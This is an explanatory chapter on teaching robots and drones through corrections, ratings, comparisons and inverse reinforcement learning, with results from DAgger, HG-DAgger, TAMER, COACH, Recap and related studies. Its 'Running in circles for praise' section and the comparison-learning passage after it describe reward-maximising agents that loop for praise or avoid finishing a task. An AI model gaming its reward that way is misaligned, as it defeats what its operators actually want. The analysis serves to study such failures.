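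It also remains to show that $\varepsilon$ gets small. Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the trained policies does nearly as well in its own situations as the best single policy could do on all the data collected. That performance may still be poor if no policy in the class fits the operator's answers well. The proof requires on the order of $uT$ rounds, which is 36,000 in the example before constants and logarithms, and unlimited driving in each round. It also requires a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which a deep network's loss doesn't have as a function of its weights. Real projects stop after a handful of rounds, so the theorem supports the algorithm's design much more than it predicts a particular robot's performance.

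### A drone among trees

In the classic test of DAgger on a real machine, a small drone learned from a pilot to fly between trees. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) used a commercial 420-gram four-rotor drone with one forward-facing camera. The drone flew at a fixed height and forward speed, and the policy controlled only its sideways speed. The policy was a weighted sum of hand-designed image features, such as texture, edges and apparent motion, plus a few numbers describing recent commands and drift. It was much simpler than a deep network, and its loss was convex (bowl-shaped), as the theory requires.

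Indoors, the drone practised on 11 arrangements of plastic trees. After three rounds of training, the pilot no longer had to intervene in any of the arrangements. The outdoor tests were in a park and a dense forest, also with three rounds of training in each.

| | Park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
| Tree density | one per 12 × 12 m | one per 3 × 3 m |
| Forward speed | about 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Flight for training | 1 km | 1.2 km |
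| Flight for testing | 800 m | 400 m |
| Average distance per failure | about 50 m | about 40 m |
| The same, leaving out branches, leaves and trees outside the camera's view | about 120 m | about 120 m |
| Human pilot | over 220 m without a failure | about 80 m per failure |

The forest drone was a newer model with a better camera, so the columns do not isolate the effect of tree density.

Ross and colleagues report that the drone avoided more than 680 trees over 3.4 kilometres. That distance equals the training and test flights added together, so the count probably includes flights by partly trained policies. Many of the trees were also easy to avoid. In the park, the drone passed 59% of them without a strong command, compared with 46% for the pilot. Distance per failure is a better measure. In the dense forest, the drone flew about half as far per failure as the person who taught it.

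About 29% of the failures in the park involved trees that the camera barely showed or missed, often because the drone turned away from one tree and slid sideways into another. Another 32% involved branches, leaves and other obstacles that were hard to see. Corrections can't help with a tree outside the picture, and they help little with a branch that the pilot can't make out on the video either. Progress was also uneven in the dense forest, where the drone flew slightly worse after the second round and much better after the third.

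### Steering a drone that does not respond

From the second round on, the pilot provided labels by moving a joystick that had no effect on the drone. He could easily tell whether the drone should go left or right, but he had trouble judging how far, and he often turned too much. Pilots normally ease off a turn when they see the view swing round. Here the tree stayed in the middle of the picture, which probably led him to push harder. Performance fell quickly when the policy began to copy these exaggerated turns.

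Ross and colleagues added a line to the video to show roughly where the pilot's command would have sent the drone. They also let him label the flight afterwards, on a recording played at a third of real speed, because in real time his reaction delay shifted each label to a later image. At that speed, a ten-minute flight takes half an hour to label.

Safety required another departure from DAgger. The algorithm calls for labels in every situation the policy reaches, including the last second before a crash, but the pilot could take over or order an emergency landing, so the data covered only situations he considered safe. Ross and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds if some learnable policy can stay within those situations.

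Even a patient labeller is inconsistent, partly because people act on memory as well as on what they currently see (*Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations*, 2022).

### Letting the operator take the controls

Some versions of DAgger carry out the operator's commands only some of the time. At each step, a weighted random choice decides whether the machine follows the operator or the learned policy, so the machine seems to the operator to respond late. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, suspected that this makes the operator's commands worse as training labels, because the policy they trained with DAgger in simulation became unstable in later rounds, when it had control more often.

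In human-gated DAgger, the policy drives the car until a human supervisor judges the situation unsafe. She then takes sole control until the car is safe again and hands it back to the policy. The program stores only what she does while in control. Because the car responds normally to her commands, they should resemble her ordinary driving.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car, with a safety driver aboard, that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. The network received positions and distances instead of camera images. All three methods (cloning alone, DAgger and HG-DAgger) started from the same cloned policy, trained on 10,000 labels, and then collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In roughly a kilometre of test driving, the policy from cloning alone left the road six times and hit one car. The DAgger policy left the road once and hit one car,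 while the HG-DAgger policy did neither on the same five layouts. Both kinds of correction seem to improve on cloning, but the difference between them is too small to rank them, and Kelly and colleagues warn that the road test was too small for firm conclusions.

The Cycle-of-Learning project, which involved the US Army Research Laboratory, compared three ways of teaching a simulated drone to land within half a metre of the centre of a platform. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, four people each taught the drone for 4, 8, 12 or 20 flights, using demonstrations alone, takeovers alone, or demonstrations for the first half and takeovers for the second. The network retrained while the person was still teaching, so a correction could change the drone's behaviour within the session.

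After 20 flights, the drone landed successfully 90% of the time when trained on the mixture of demonstrations and takeovers, and 76% of the time when trained on demonstrations alone. The mixture also used 38% fewer recorded commands. With only four flights, the methods were about equal. Takeovers alone did worst with eight flights or more, because the person had to start by rescuing a drone that behaved randomly. For the forest track, this suggests driving first and correcting afterwards. The 38% reduction doesn't measure how much of the operator's time is saved, though, because she has to watch the whole of any flight in which she might need to intervene. A separate vision program gave the network the platform's position, so the network could not have learned the wrong visual cue.

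The orchard drone of Wei and colleagues also learned from takeovers. At the average recording rate, the takeovers came to nearly six minutes of piloting in the first round and about 40 seconds in the third. The researchers then stopped collecting data, although more should in principle have helped. As the policy improved, the pilot found it harder to judge whether the drone was about to hit something. He tended to wait until it was close to crashing, which made the data inconsistent and risked making the policy worse.

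This also complicates the main measure of success, the share of the flight under human control. A pilot who waits longer before intervening lowers that share even if the policy hasn't changed. The pilot didn't know which of three competing controllers was flying, which makes the comparison between controllers fairer but doesn't improve the comparison between early and late rounds.

### Changing the settings of a planner

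Corrections can also leave the choice of actions to conventional software, as in the obstacle-course tests with four interventions. APPLD (Adaptive Planner Parameter Learning from Demonstration) learns a planner's settings from a full drive. Xiao and colleagues tested it on a four-wheeled ground robot in a maze. One of the researchers drove the robot through the maze once, in 52 seconds, with a game controller.

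A program first split the drive into four pieces at the points where the patterns in the laser readings and the driving changed: curved walls, an obstacle field, a narrow corridor and open space. For each piece, it tried many combinations of eight settings and kept the one whose commands came closest to the driver's. This is behavioural cloning with eight adjustable numbers instead of a network's weights. A small network then learned to recognise the kind of place from the laser readings, so that the robot could switch settings as it drove. The search took about eight hours on a laptop. That is a long time for a soldier who wants to teach a robot on the spot, but Xiao and colleagues expect that better engineering could shorten it.

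Unlike an end-to-end network, the planner still checks its commands against the obstacles it detects. The U.S. Army announcement lists safety and explainability among the benefits that the method retains. But the safety margin is one of the settings the method learns, and among the curved walls it fell from the manufacturer's 0.30 metres to 0.19. A driver who takes corners tightly can therefore teach the robot to pass closer to walls.

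The method can't learn any behavior that the settings can't express. A conventional planner treats a closed barrier as an obstacle to get around, and no combination of maximum speed and safety margin will make it wait. The forest-track operator could teach such a robot to drive her track smoothly, but not to follow her rule about waiting at the barrier.

Papers differ on how good the result can be. Xiao and colleagues found that the robot could outperform its human driver. *APPLR* (Xu, Dhamankar and colleagues, 2020), which shares several researchers with that work, says that learning from demonstrations ties the robot to the training environment and to the level of a possibly mediocre demonstrator. These claims can both be right, because the planner may execute a driving style more efficiently than the person who showed it, but nothing in the training makes it search for a better style.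 *APPLR* therefore replaces the human with trial and error in many simulated environments.

### Combining corrections with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score, can use the parts of a drive that takeover methods discard, because the score also applies to the policy's own actions. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, added reinforcement learning to Cycle-of-Learning in simulation and found the combination needed less practice than the leading reinforcement-learning algorithms of the time.

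The robotics company Physical Intelligence has since done something similar with a large VLA on real robot arms, using a method called Recap (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π\*0.6*). The arms attempt a task, a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert takes over during some attempts to fix mistakes. A second network, the value function, learns from recordings of all these attempts to predict how many steps remain until success, with a heavy penalty for failure.

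The program uses those predictions to judge each action. In simplified form, if $L$ is the predicted number of steps left, the advantage of what the robot did over the next $N$ steps is

$$A = L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}} - N$$

Suppose the forest-track robot has 600 steps to go. If the prediction is 550 after 50 steps of driving, the robot has progressed as expected and the advantage is 0. If the robot has wandered off and the prediction is 640, the advantage is −90. The program marks each action as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise, then trains the VLA on all of them with the mark as an extra input. In use, the robot always receives the positive mark, to prompt the kind of action that went well.

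The program makes an exception for human corrections, marking them as positive whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always correct well, but they doubt that corrections are enough by themselves. A takeover disrupts the task, even experts intervene with uneven quality, and intervening cannot make a policy faster. In their system, corrections mainly remove large mistakes and show the robot actions it would not have tried.

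On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, Recap more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These figures are for the full method, so they don't show how much the corrections contributed. The arms were also stationary, and their failed attempts did little harm. A ground vehicle that learns from failed attempts at stopping needs a test area where overrunning does little harm.

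### The operator grabs the controls two seconds late

Suppose the forest-track robot approaches the closed barrier at one metre per second. It should start braking three metres away but doesn't. The operator notices late, takes over one metre from the barrier and brakes hard. In the two seconds before the takeover, the policy issued 20 wrong commands.

HG-DAgger and the other takeover methods drop those 20 commands and store the hard braking. The early demonstrations still show gentle braking from three metres, but they evidently did not cover this approach, perhaps because the robot arrived slightly faster or at an angle. The new data cover only the last metre of it. The next policy may therefore drive on as before and brake hard at the last moment instead of slowing down early. Kelly and colleagues warn in a footnote that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the human cannot quickly recognise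 and react to danger.

Marking every command in a fixed period before a takeover as bad doesn't solve the problem, because an operator's delay varies from one takeover to the next. If she takes half a second to react, a two-second window marks 15 good commands as bad along with 5 bad ones. A half-second window leaves 15 bad commands unmarked if she takes two seconds. The orchard pilot's delay also grew as the policy improved. The mistake may also have happened much earlier, for example in the speed at which the robot came out of the last bend.

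| Method | Commands before the takeover | The operator's own commands | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger with slowed replay | She gives the right command for each | They have no effect on the robot | She labels as she would drive |
| HG-DAgger, Cycle-of-Learning, orchard drone | The program drops them | The program stores them as correct | She takes over as soon as the robot leaves the safe region |
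| Fixed window before the takeover | The program marks them as bad | The program stores them as correct | Her delay is always the same |
| Recap | The program judges them by the predicted steps left | The program always marks them as good | The predictions reflect danger, and she corrects well |

Recap comes closest to finding the earlier mistakes automatically, because the predicted number of steps should jump when the robot fails to brake. But the value function learns from what happened next, including the rescue. If the operator always stops the robot just in time and the drive still counts as a success, rolling towards a barrier at full speed ends well in the recordings. The better she is at late rescues, the less dangerous the approach looks in the data. Marking every drive with an emergency takeover as a failure would counter this, but it would also penalise the good driving earlier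 in the same drive.

Labelling a recording is probably the best of these options for the barrier. Slow replay was awkward for the forest pilot because he had to judge the size of a turn without feeling the drone respond. The forest-track operator mainly has to find when braking should have begun, and she can do that on a paused video.

### Does silence mean approval?

For most of a supervised drive the operator does nothing, and a program could treat this inaction as feedback too. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) cites work by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues whose title describes interventions as "both explicit and implicit feedback". The explicit feedback is the takeover itself, and the implicit feedback is the time in which the operator could have taken over but didn't.

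An operator's silence is weaker evidence that an action was good when the policy errs more often. Suppose she never interrupts a good action and catches 70% of bad ones in time. If 5% of the policy's actions are bad, only about 1.6% of those she lets pass are bad, so her silence is good evidence. At a difficult barrier where half the actions are bad, that figure rises to 23%. Silence is therefore least reliable where the robot most needs correcting. These figures also assume that she is watching, because an operator looking at her phone lets every action pass.

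In HG-DAgger, the human by definition takes over exactly when the car leaves the region she considers safe, so the absence of a takeover means only that she considers the situation safe enough, not that she would have driven the same way. Kelly and colleagues use the takeovers to estimate when the policy can be trusted. They train several networks, use the disagreement between their commands as a measure of uncertainty, and record it at each takeover. The threshold for trusting the policy is the average uncertainty over the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, policies that started with uncertainty below the threshold hit other cars about a twelfth as often as those that started above it.

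An operator who takes over late would push that threshold too high, because by then the robot is usually deeper into unfamiliar territory and the doubt is higher. In the road test, raising the threshold by a fairly small factor was enough to make dangerous areas count as safe.

A lack of correction is even harder to interpret when the robot does the right thing. When it stops at the barrier, the operator rightly leaves the controls alone, whether it stopped for the bar or for the red post, and none of these methods would record the difference. She could have something to correct only if the robot encountered a red post with no barrier, or a barrier with no red post.

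## Learning from ratings and inferring the operator's goal

To correct a robot, the operator has to produce the better action herself. But many people who couldn't steer a drone between trees can still tell a good flight from a bad one. Conant compares them to basketball fans, who can judge a three-point shot without being able to make one.

A program can use such judgements to predict how the operator would rate each action. It can also try to infer what she wants and represent it as a reward function, which gives states or actions a numerical score. Her driving can serve as evidence for that score too, including the 40 recorded drives on the forest track.

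### Predicting the rating of each action

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, treats teaching by ratings as a prediction problem. The operator watches the robot and presses a key for "good" or "bad". The program assumes that she has some function $H(s,a)$ in mind, which gives her rating of action $a$ in situation $s$. It learns an estimate $\hat H$ from her key presses, and at every step the robot takes the action with the highest predicted rating:

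$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s,a')$$

A robot trained with TAMER doesn't plan ahead, because the operator does that when she rates its actions. If she approves of braking three metres before a barrier, she already has the barrier in mind.

To allow for the delay in people's ratings, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, trained a deep network to minimise

$$w\,\bigl[\hat H(s,a)-h\bigr]^2$$

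where $h$ is the rating and $w$ is the probability that the operator meant it for that particular action. They assumed that people rate something that happened between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, with every moment in that interval equally likely. For a robot that issues ten commands a second, each rating is spread over 38 commands, with a weight of about 0.026 each.

Suppose the forest-track robot approaches the barrier at one metre per second and fails to brake at three metres, and the operator presses "bad" when it is one metre away. The program attaches the rating to every command between 5 metres and 1.2 metres from the barrier. Twenty of those 38 commands were fine, because the robot had no reason to brake yet, so this one rating gives the network about as much wrong information as right. Over many approaches, the network learns to tell the two kinds of command apart, provided that the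 operator also presses "good" while the robot is driving correctly at four or five metres.

The original TAMER predicted ratings with a weighted sum of features chosen by a programmer. Deep TAMER predicts them from images, which is hard to learn from the few ratings a person gives. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained an autoencoder in advance, on random play and without ratings, to compress 51,200 pixel values into 100 numbers. The person's ratings then had to train only a small network with two layers of 16 units. The program also stored and reused every rating, so it could update the network every ten steps even though people gave a rating only about every 25 steps.

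After a ten-minute practice session, nine people each spent 15 minutes training the program to play the Atari bowling game. All nine programs at least matched their trainer's score, and six beat it. On average, the programs passed their trainers after seven minutes and a professional game tester after 15. Nine other people trained the original TAMER on the same images, and it learned nothing useful.

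Bowling suits the method unusually well because the program has only four actions to choose from and the result of a throw is visible within seconds. The results also depended on the assumed delay before the trainer gives feedback. A different delay distribution, from the earlier TAMER work, gave worse results, probably because trainers waited to see the pins fall, two to four seconds after the throw. An operator watching a robot on a track has no equivalent moment to wait for, and her delay may differ between a bend and a barrier. Vernon Lawhern, one of the researchers, told Conant that having a person constantly teach a machine is infeasible in most situations.

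### Praise that fades as the robot improves

TAMER assumes that the operator's rating of an action stays the same while the robot learns. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with people who trained a cartoon dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain cells of a grid. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds it was bad (it walked straight through the forbidden cells), alright (it took a detour) or good (it took the shortest permitted route). In the third round every dog took the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of that detour an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. Even the sign of the average rating therefore depended on the dog's earlier behaviour.

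MacGlashan and colleagues propose the advantage function as a model of such ratings:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is how well the robot does if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its current policy $\pi$ afterwards, and $V^\pi(s)$ is how well it does on average if it follows $\pi$ from state $s$ onward. The advantage is positive when taking the action is better than following the policy would be on average.

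At the point three metres from the barrier, let braking in time be worth 10, braking late 6 and rolling on 0. An operator who rates by advantage would then give these ratings:

| What the robot usually does | Average result | Rating for braking in time | Rating for braking late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls on | 0 | +10 | +6 |
| Brakes late | 6 | +4 | 0 |
| Brakes in time nine times in ten, otherwise rolls on | 9 | +1 | −3 |
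| Brakes in time | 10 | 0 | −4 |

As the robot learns to brake in time, the operator praises it less for doing so and eventually stops. The operator praises late braking at first but criticizes it later, as happened with the detour in the experiment.

TAMER can't model these ratings correctly because it fits one fixed rating to each action. Suppose the operator rates timely braking +10 once, early on, and +1 nine times after the robot has improved. The average is 1.9. If she rated late braking +6 early on and never again, TAMER still predicts +6 for it, so the robot goes back to braking late until she rates that negatively. MacGlashan and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of unlearning in a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They used many rapid rewards to train it to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed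 still. They rewarded it once for that, and it drove off, because this weaker reward had pulled TAMER's predicted rating for staying still below the one for moving forward.

Their own method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the rating $f$ to adjust the policy directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Any positive rating, however weak, makes the action more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. The step size depends on $\alpha$ and on the strength of the rating. If the ratings match the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change improves. This guarantee still holds if the operator rates every action available in a situation too high by the same amount. But to rate by advantage, she has to know what the robot currently tends to do, which she can only estimate by watching it.

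The TurtleBot learned five behaviours with COACH, such as following a ball or going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. It made a decision every 33 milliseconds from camera images. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed on the two that combined several steps. This is one of the few results on a real vehicle in this line of work. But the trainer was a co-author who knew how the algorithm worked, and the researchers hand-designed the image features around the colours of the two objects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to deep networks that learn from raw pixels in the video game Minecraft.

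(An unrelated method has the same acronym. In the COACH that *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) builds on, the person's signal of +1 or −1 is corrective advice about the action, where MacGlashan's trainer says how good it was.)

### Choosing the better of two drives

An operator whose standards rise over the afternoon can still say which of two drives was better. Learning from comparisons uses only such choices. The program gives each drive a total reward $R$, the sum of the rewards that a network predicts for its steps, and assumes that the operator prefers drive A to drive B with probability

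$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

If the rewards are equal, she picks each drive half the time. If they differ by 1, she picks the higher-reward drive 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the choices she actually made as probable as possible. A second stage then uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to maximize predicted reward.

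The second stage can take a lot of practice. Warnell and colleagues contrast Deep TAMER with a 2017 system of this type by Christiano and colleagues, which needed a simulator running in the background and around ten million steps of practice. Operators of real vehicles can't supply that many steps, so the method in that form requires a good simulator.

Unlike ratings, comparisons also do not show whether either drive was acceptable. If the robot hits the barrier in both drives, the operator can still prefer the gentler collision, but her answer does not show that both were unacceptable. The formula depends only on the difference between the two totals, so adding the same amount to both does not change the result.

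### Inferring a reward function from the drives

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the operator's demonstrations instead of ratings. It infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that scores well on it.

Suppose the operator reaches a fork and takes 30 metres of gravel rather than a 20-metre short cut across grass. Give each metre of gravel a penalty of 1 and each metre of grass a penalty of $w$. Her choice makes sense only if $20w > 30$, so $w$ is more than 1.5. At another fork the gravel route is 100 metres and the grass is again 20, and she crosses the grass, so $w$ is less than 5. The program can now predict her choice at some forks she never drove. If the gravel is 120 metres long and the grass 20, it should take the grass. If the gravel is 60 metres long, the break-even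 value of $w$ is 3, and her two choices don't determine which route she would take.

People don't always choose the best route, so one inconsistent drive would break this reasoning. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes instead that better drives are more probable. When the robot's commands have predictable results, the probability of a whole drive $\tau$ is

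$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}$$

where the sum runs over every drive the robot could have made. The program picks the reward function that makes the operator's recorded drives most probable. For any two drives this is the comparison formula again. A drive with 1 more point of reward is 2.7 times as probable, and 2.7 to 1 is 73%. A demonstration therefore works like a choice of one drive over all the others.

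The sum $Z$ is hard to compute because it has too many terms. A three-minute drive has 1,800 steps, so even with only ten possible commands at each step, there are $10^{1800}$ terms. Goecks describes two methods that address this. Guided Cost Learning estimates $Z$ from a sample of drives, made by a policy that it trains at the same time. Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL) avoids the sum by training two networks against each other. The first learns to tell the human's drives from the policy's. The second, the policy, learns to produce drives that the first classifies as human. GAIL yields a policy, but in its usual form nobody can extract the reward from the first network.

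### Would a goal carry over better than copied actions?

Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Sparse Demonstrations*, give the usual reason for the extra trouble. A reward or cost function is a more compact, higher-level description of a task than a policy, and they say that learning one has generalised better and needed less data. Spelled out, the argument for better transfer goes like this:

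1. The operator drives well enough for her actions to reveal what she wants.
2. Her drives are enough to identify that goal.
3. The goal stays the same in a new place, even where the right commands differ.
4. In the new place, the robot can recognise what the goal refers to and find actions that achieve it.
5. So a robot that has inferred the goal will act correctly in places where copied actions would fail.

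The most plausible claim is that the goal stays the same. "Stop at closed barriers" applies on every track, while the steering commands from one clearing are useless on another. The assumption that the operator's driving reveals what she wants is less safe. An inverse reinforcement learner would infer that the person who drove over-cautiously in the obstacle course values slowness.

Recognising what the goal refers to is hard. A reward function that takes camera images as input is itself a network trained on the same 40 drives, so it can misjudge a barrier in the rain just as a copied policy can. In that case, inverse reinforcement learning moves the transfer problem from the policy to the reward function. It helps most when the reward has few terms and a separate component, such as a reliable terrain classifier, supplies the inputs.

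The main objection is that the operator's drives do not identify her goal, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The problem has been known since Ng and Russell described it in 2000. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so every drive scores 0 and is optimal, including the operator's drives and one into the ditch. Doubling every reward also leaves the best drive unchanged, as does adding a bonus for reaching any place and subtracting the same bonus for leaving it.

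The maximum-entropy form rules out the zero reward, under which all drives are equally probable and 40 tidy drives along the track would be extremely unlikely. If there were only 1,000 possible drives, each would have a probability of 0.1% under the zero reward. A reward function that gives the operator's drive 10 points more than the rest raises that drive's probability to about 96%, so the program selects that function over the zero reward.

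But it can't separate reward functions that make the same predictions about the recorded drives. Each of the 40 drives has the same probability whether the robot gets ten points for stopping at a bar or ten points for stopping at a red post, because the bar and the post always stood together. Goecks credits the maximum-entropy approach with avoiding the ambiguity and giving a unique, though randomised, solution. That is true of the robot's behaviour in situations the data covers, but not of the reward function, which the robot will use on the next track.

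So the argument from goals holds only when the demonstrations, or the designer's choice of terms, rule out the wrong goals. The example of the two forks with gravel and grass worked because someone had decided in advance that only the type of ground mattered.

### A ground robot, a landing drone and a few keyframes

Early work on unmanned systems mostly kept the reward function small or stayed close to the demonstrated task. In 2018, the US Army Research Laboratory taught a wheeled Husky robot to keep near the edge of a road, using a program that inferred preferences between kinds of terrain from driving demonstrations. Because the reward has one weight for each kind of terrain, a few drives can be enough to change the robot's behaviour, which suits the laboratory's aim of teaching robots in the field. However, this reward cannot represent preferences about anything other than terrain, such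 as a closed barrier.

For a university course project, Goecks and two fellow students used GAIL to train a simulated drone to land on a parked vehicle. A human pilot demonstrated 100 landings in 28 minutes. The policy received 15 numbers, including the drone's position and speed and the landing pad's location in the image, which a separate vision program supplied. It passed the pilot's average score after about 100 rounds of training and reached the upper end of the pilot's range after about 400.

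The person spent only half an hour, but the whole run took 48 hours and 10,429 simulated landing attempts, too many to risk with a real drone. The study also provides little evidence on whether goals transfer, because GAIL left no reward function to reuse and the test was the same landing task. In a simulated moon-landing game, the students tried sets of up to 10,035 demonstrations and got their best result with 25, though they also varied the network's size between runs.

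Jin and colleagues asked much less of the demonstrator. Their operator specifies a few keyframes, which are positions the drone should reach at certain times, and doesn't fly at all. The program then looks for a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) whose best flight passes close to the keyframes. It repeatedly computes the flight that minimises the current cost, measures how far this flight misses the keyframes, and adjusts the cost's parameters to reduce the gap.

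People are bad at guessing how fast a drone can move, so the program also learns a time-warping function, which converts the times the operator asks for into times the drone can meet. If the operator asks for the second keyframe after two seconds and the motors need three, the function maps 2 to 3, and the program doesn't have to distort the cost function to account for the delay.

They tested the method on a simulated robot arm and on a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) flying among obstacles that its software did not model. They report that the learned cost carried over to new conditions, such as a different starting point, which is an advantage over a stored path that works only from its original start. However, their cost depends only on the drone's own state and commands. If the operator placed her keyframes to lead the drone around a tree, the drone would learn the detour without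 any record of the tree, and would still take the detour after the tree was cut down. The method also needs an accurate mathematical model of the drone's motion, so an engineer has to supply one before the operator can place her keyframes.

### Running in circles for praise

Everything so far assumes that the program interprets the operator's signals roughly as she means them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, showed that this assumption can fail badly with praise. They asked 39 people to train cartoon dogs to walk along a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Each person rated single steps on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (treats).

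The researchers then added up the ratings along a six-step loop that goes up the path and back through the garden to its start. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people. A dog that maximized its reward would therefore keep repeating this loop, accepting the scolding in the garden to get more praise on the path, and never enter the house.

People used praise to tell the dog that a step was correct. About half also praised any step that stayed on the path, even one leading away from the house, so a dog could collect rewards by pacing up and down.

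The loop wouldn't matter if dogs didn't look ahead, but most of the teachers seemed to think they do, since they said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues repeated the task with purely physical rewards and punishments for one group and purely verbal ones for another. They found such loops in 36 of 40 people in the first group and 35 of 40 in the second, so the wording of the scale wasn't to blame either.

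Ho and colleagues tested whether people would stop praising intermediate steps once they saw a dog going in circles. They had 180 people teach programs that learned during the teaching. Some programs tried to maximise the ratings, and others used them as evidence of which actions the teacher considered correct. People taught the complete task to the programs that used ratings as evidence. They taught the reward-maximising programs to keep the dog on the path, but couldn't reliably get it into the house. In simulations, all the reward-maximising programs learned the complete task from a teacher who rewarded only the entry into the house and punished steps backwards or into the garden, but the people in the experiment kept praising the intermediate steps.

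Suppose that on the forest track the operator presses "good" for every ten metres of progress and "bad" each time the robot turns round. If the robot drives 50 metres, turns, drives back without being rated and turns again, it gains 5 points and loses 2, so each lap earns 3. If stopping at the barrier earns a single "good" and ends the drive, a robot that maximises its total score has reason to keep driving laps instead of stopping.

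TAMER largely avoids this problem because it never adds up future ratings. It would have trouble with teachers who praise every step on the path, since steps forward and backward would then have the same predicted rating. COACH avoids the problem by treating a rating as a comment on the current policy, but people don't quite rate the way it assumes. After a preprogrammed dog had walked the route perfectly for seven days in a row, they still rated its intermediate steps at about 0.4, although the advantage of those steps would be 0.

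Learning from comparisons can bring the problem back. If the operator compares clips of equal length, adding one point to every step leaves all her predicted choices unchanged. The learned reward function may therefore slightly reward or slightly penalize every step, and her answers can't determine which. If it rewards every step, a robot whose drive ends at the barrier scores higher by never arriving. An engineer can prevent this by fixing the length of the drive or penalizing time, but someone has to think of it, and the operator can't see that there is a choice.

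### Marking whole attempts

In the Recap method of Amin and colleagues (2025), the operator judges whole attempts instead of single actions. Recap and COACH both train on the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the robot would usually do. COACH treats the operator's rating as the advantage, so she has to keep track of the robot's current habits. Recap calculates the advantage from the predicted number of steps left, so she only has to recognise success, and what counts as success doesn't change as the robot improves.

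This calculation also removes the incentive to circle. If the robot drives a 200-step loop and returns to where it was, the predicted number of steps left hasn't changed, so all 200 steps count against it and the advantage is −200. The operator can't offset this with praise along the way, because the program doesn't collect any.

But each judgement carries very little information. The bowling trainers gave a rating about every 1.25 seconds, which would come to 144 ratings in a three-minute drive along the forest track. Under Recap, the same drive yields one mark, plus any corrections an expert makes. Amin and colleagues could work with so little feedback because they started from a large model that had already learned by copying, and because their robot arms could fail repeatedly without much damage.

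## How far taught behaviour transfers to new situations

An operator usually teaches a robot in one place and then wants to use it in others. Transfer is how well the taught behaviour works in situations outside the training data. A transfer score means little unless the reader knows what changed between training and testing.

### What can change

| What changes | Example on the forest track | Do the 40 drives cover it? |
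|---|---|---|
| Starting position | The robot starts half a metre further left, or at an angle | Partly, because no two drives start in exactly the same way |
| Appearance and weather | Rain, dusk or snow | No, apart from moving shadows and clouds |
| Layout | Another track, or a barrier just after a bend | Only the bends of this one track |
| Object | A yellow barrier, a chain, or a barrier without a red post | No |
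| Instruction or task | "Wait until the barrier opens, then drive on" | No |
| Vehicle | A heavier robot with a higher camera | No |

In real use, several of these tend to change at once. For example, a different track in November has different bends, wet leaves and probably another make of barrier.

All six changes are external and would occur even if the operator were driving. They differ from the covariate shift that the policy's own errors cause, as when the robot drifts to the edge of the usual track on a dry day. Corrections given only on dry days help the robot recover from drifting but don't prepare it for rain. The two problems also make each other worse, because a policy that steers slightly worse in the rain will more often take the robot to the edge of the track, where both its position and the weather are unfamiliar.

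In their simulation study *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Local Planner for UAV Obstacle Avoidance*, He, Aouf and colleagues (2020) used a conventional planner instead of a person as the teacher. The planner flew a drone with a depth camera to ten goals. One network learned to copy the planner's commands from recordings of these flights. Another learned from the same recordings and then trained for 50,000 steps with reinforcement learning. Each network flew 50 test flights in each simulated world.

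| Simulated world | Planner | Cloning alone | Cloning, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training world | 96% | 22% | 90% |
| The same world with a tall building added | 96% | 16% | 72% |
| Rocks | not tested | 0% | 98% |
| Neighbourhood | not tested | 0% | 90% |

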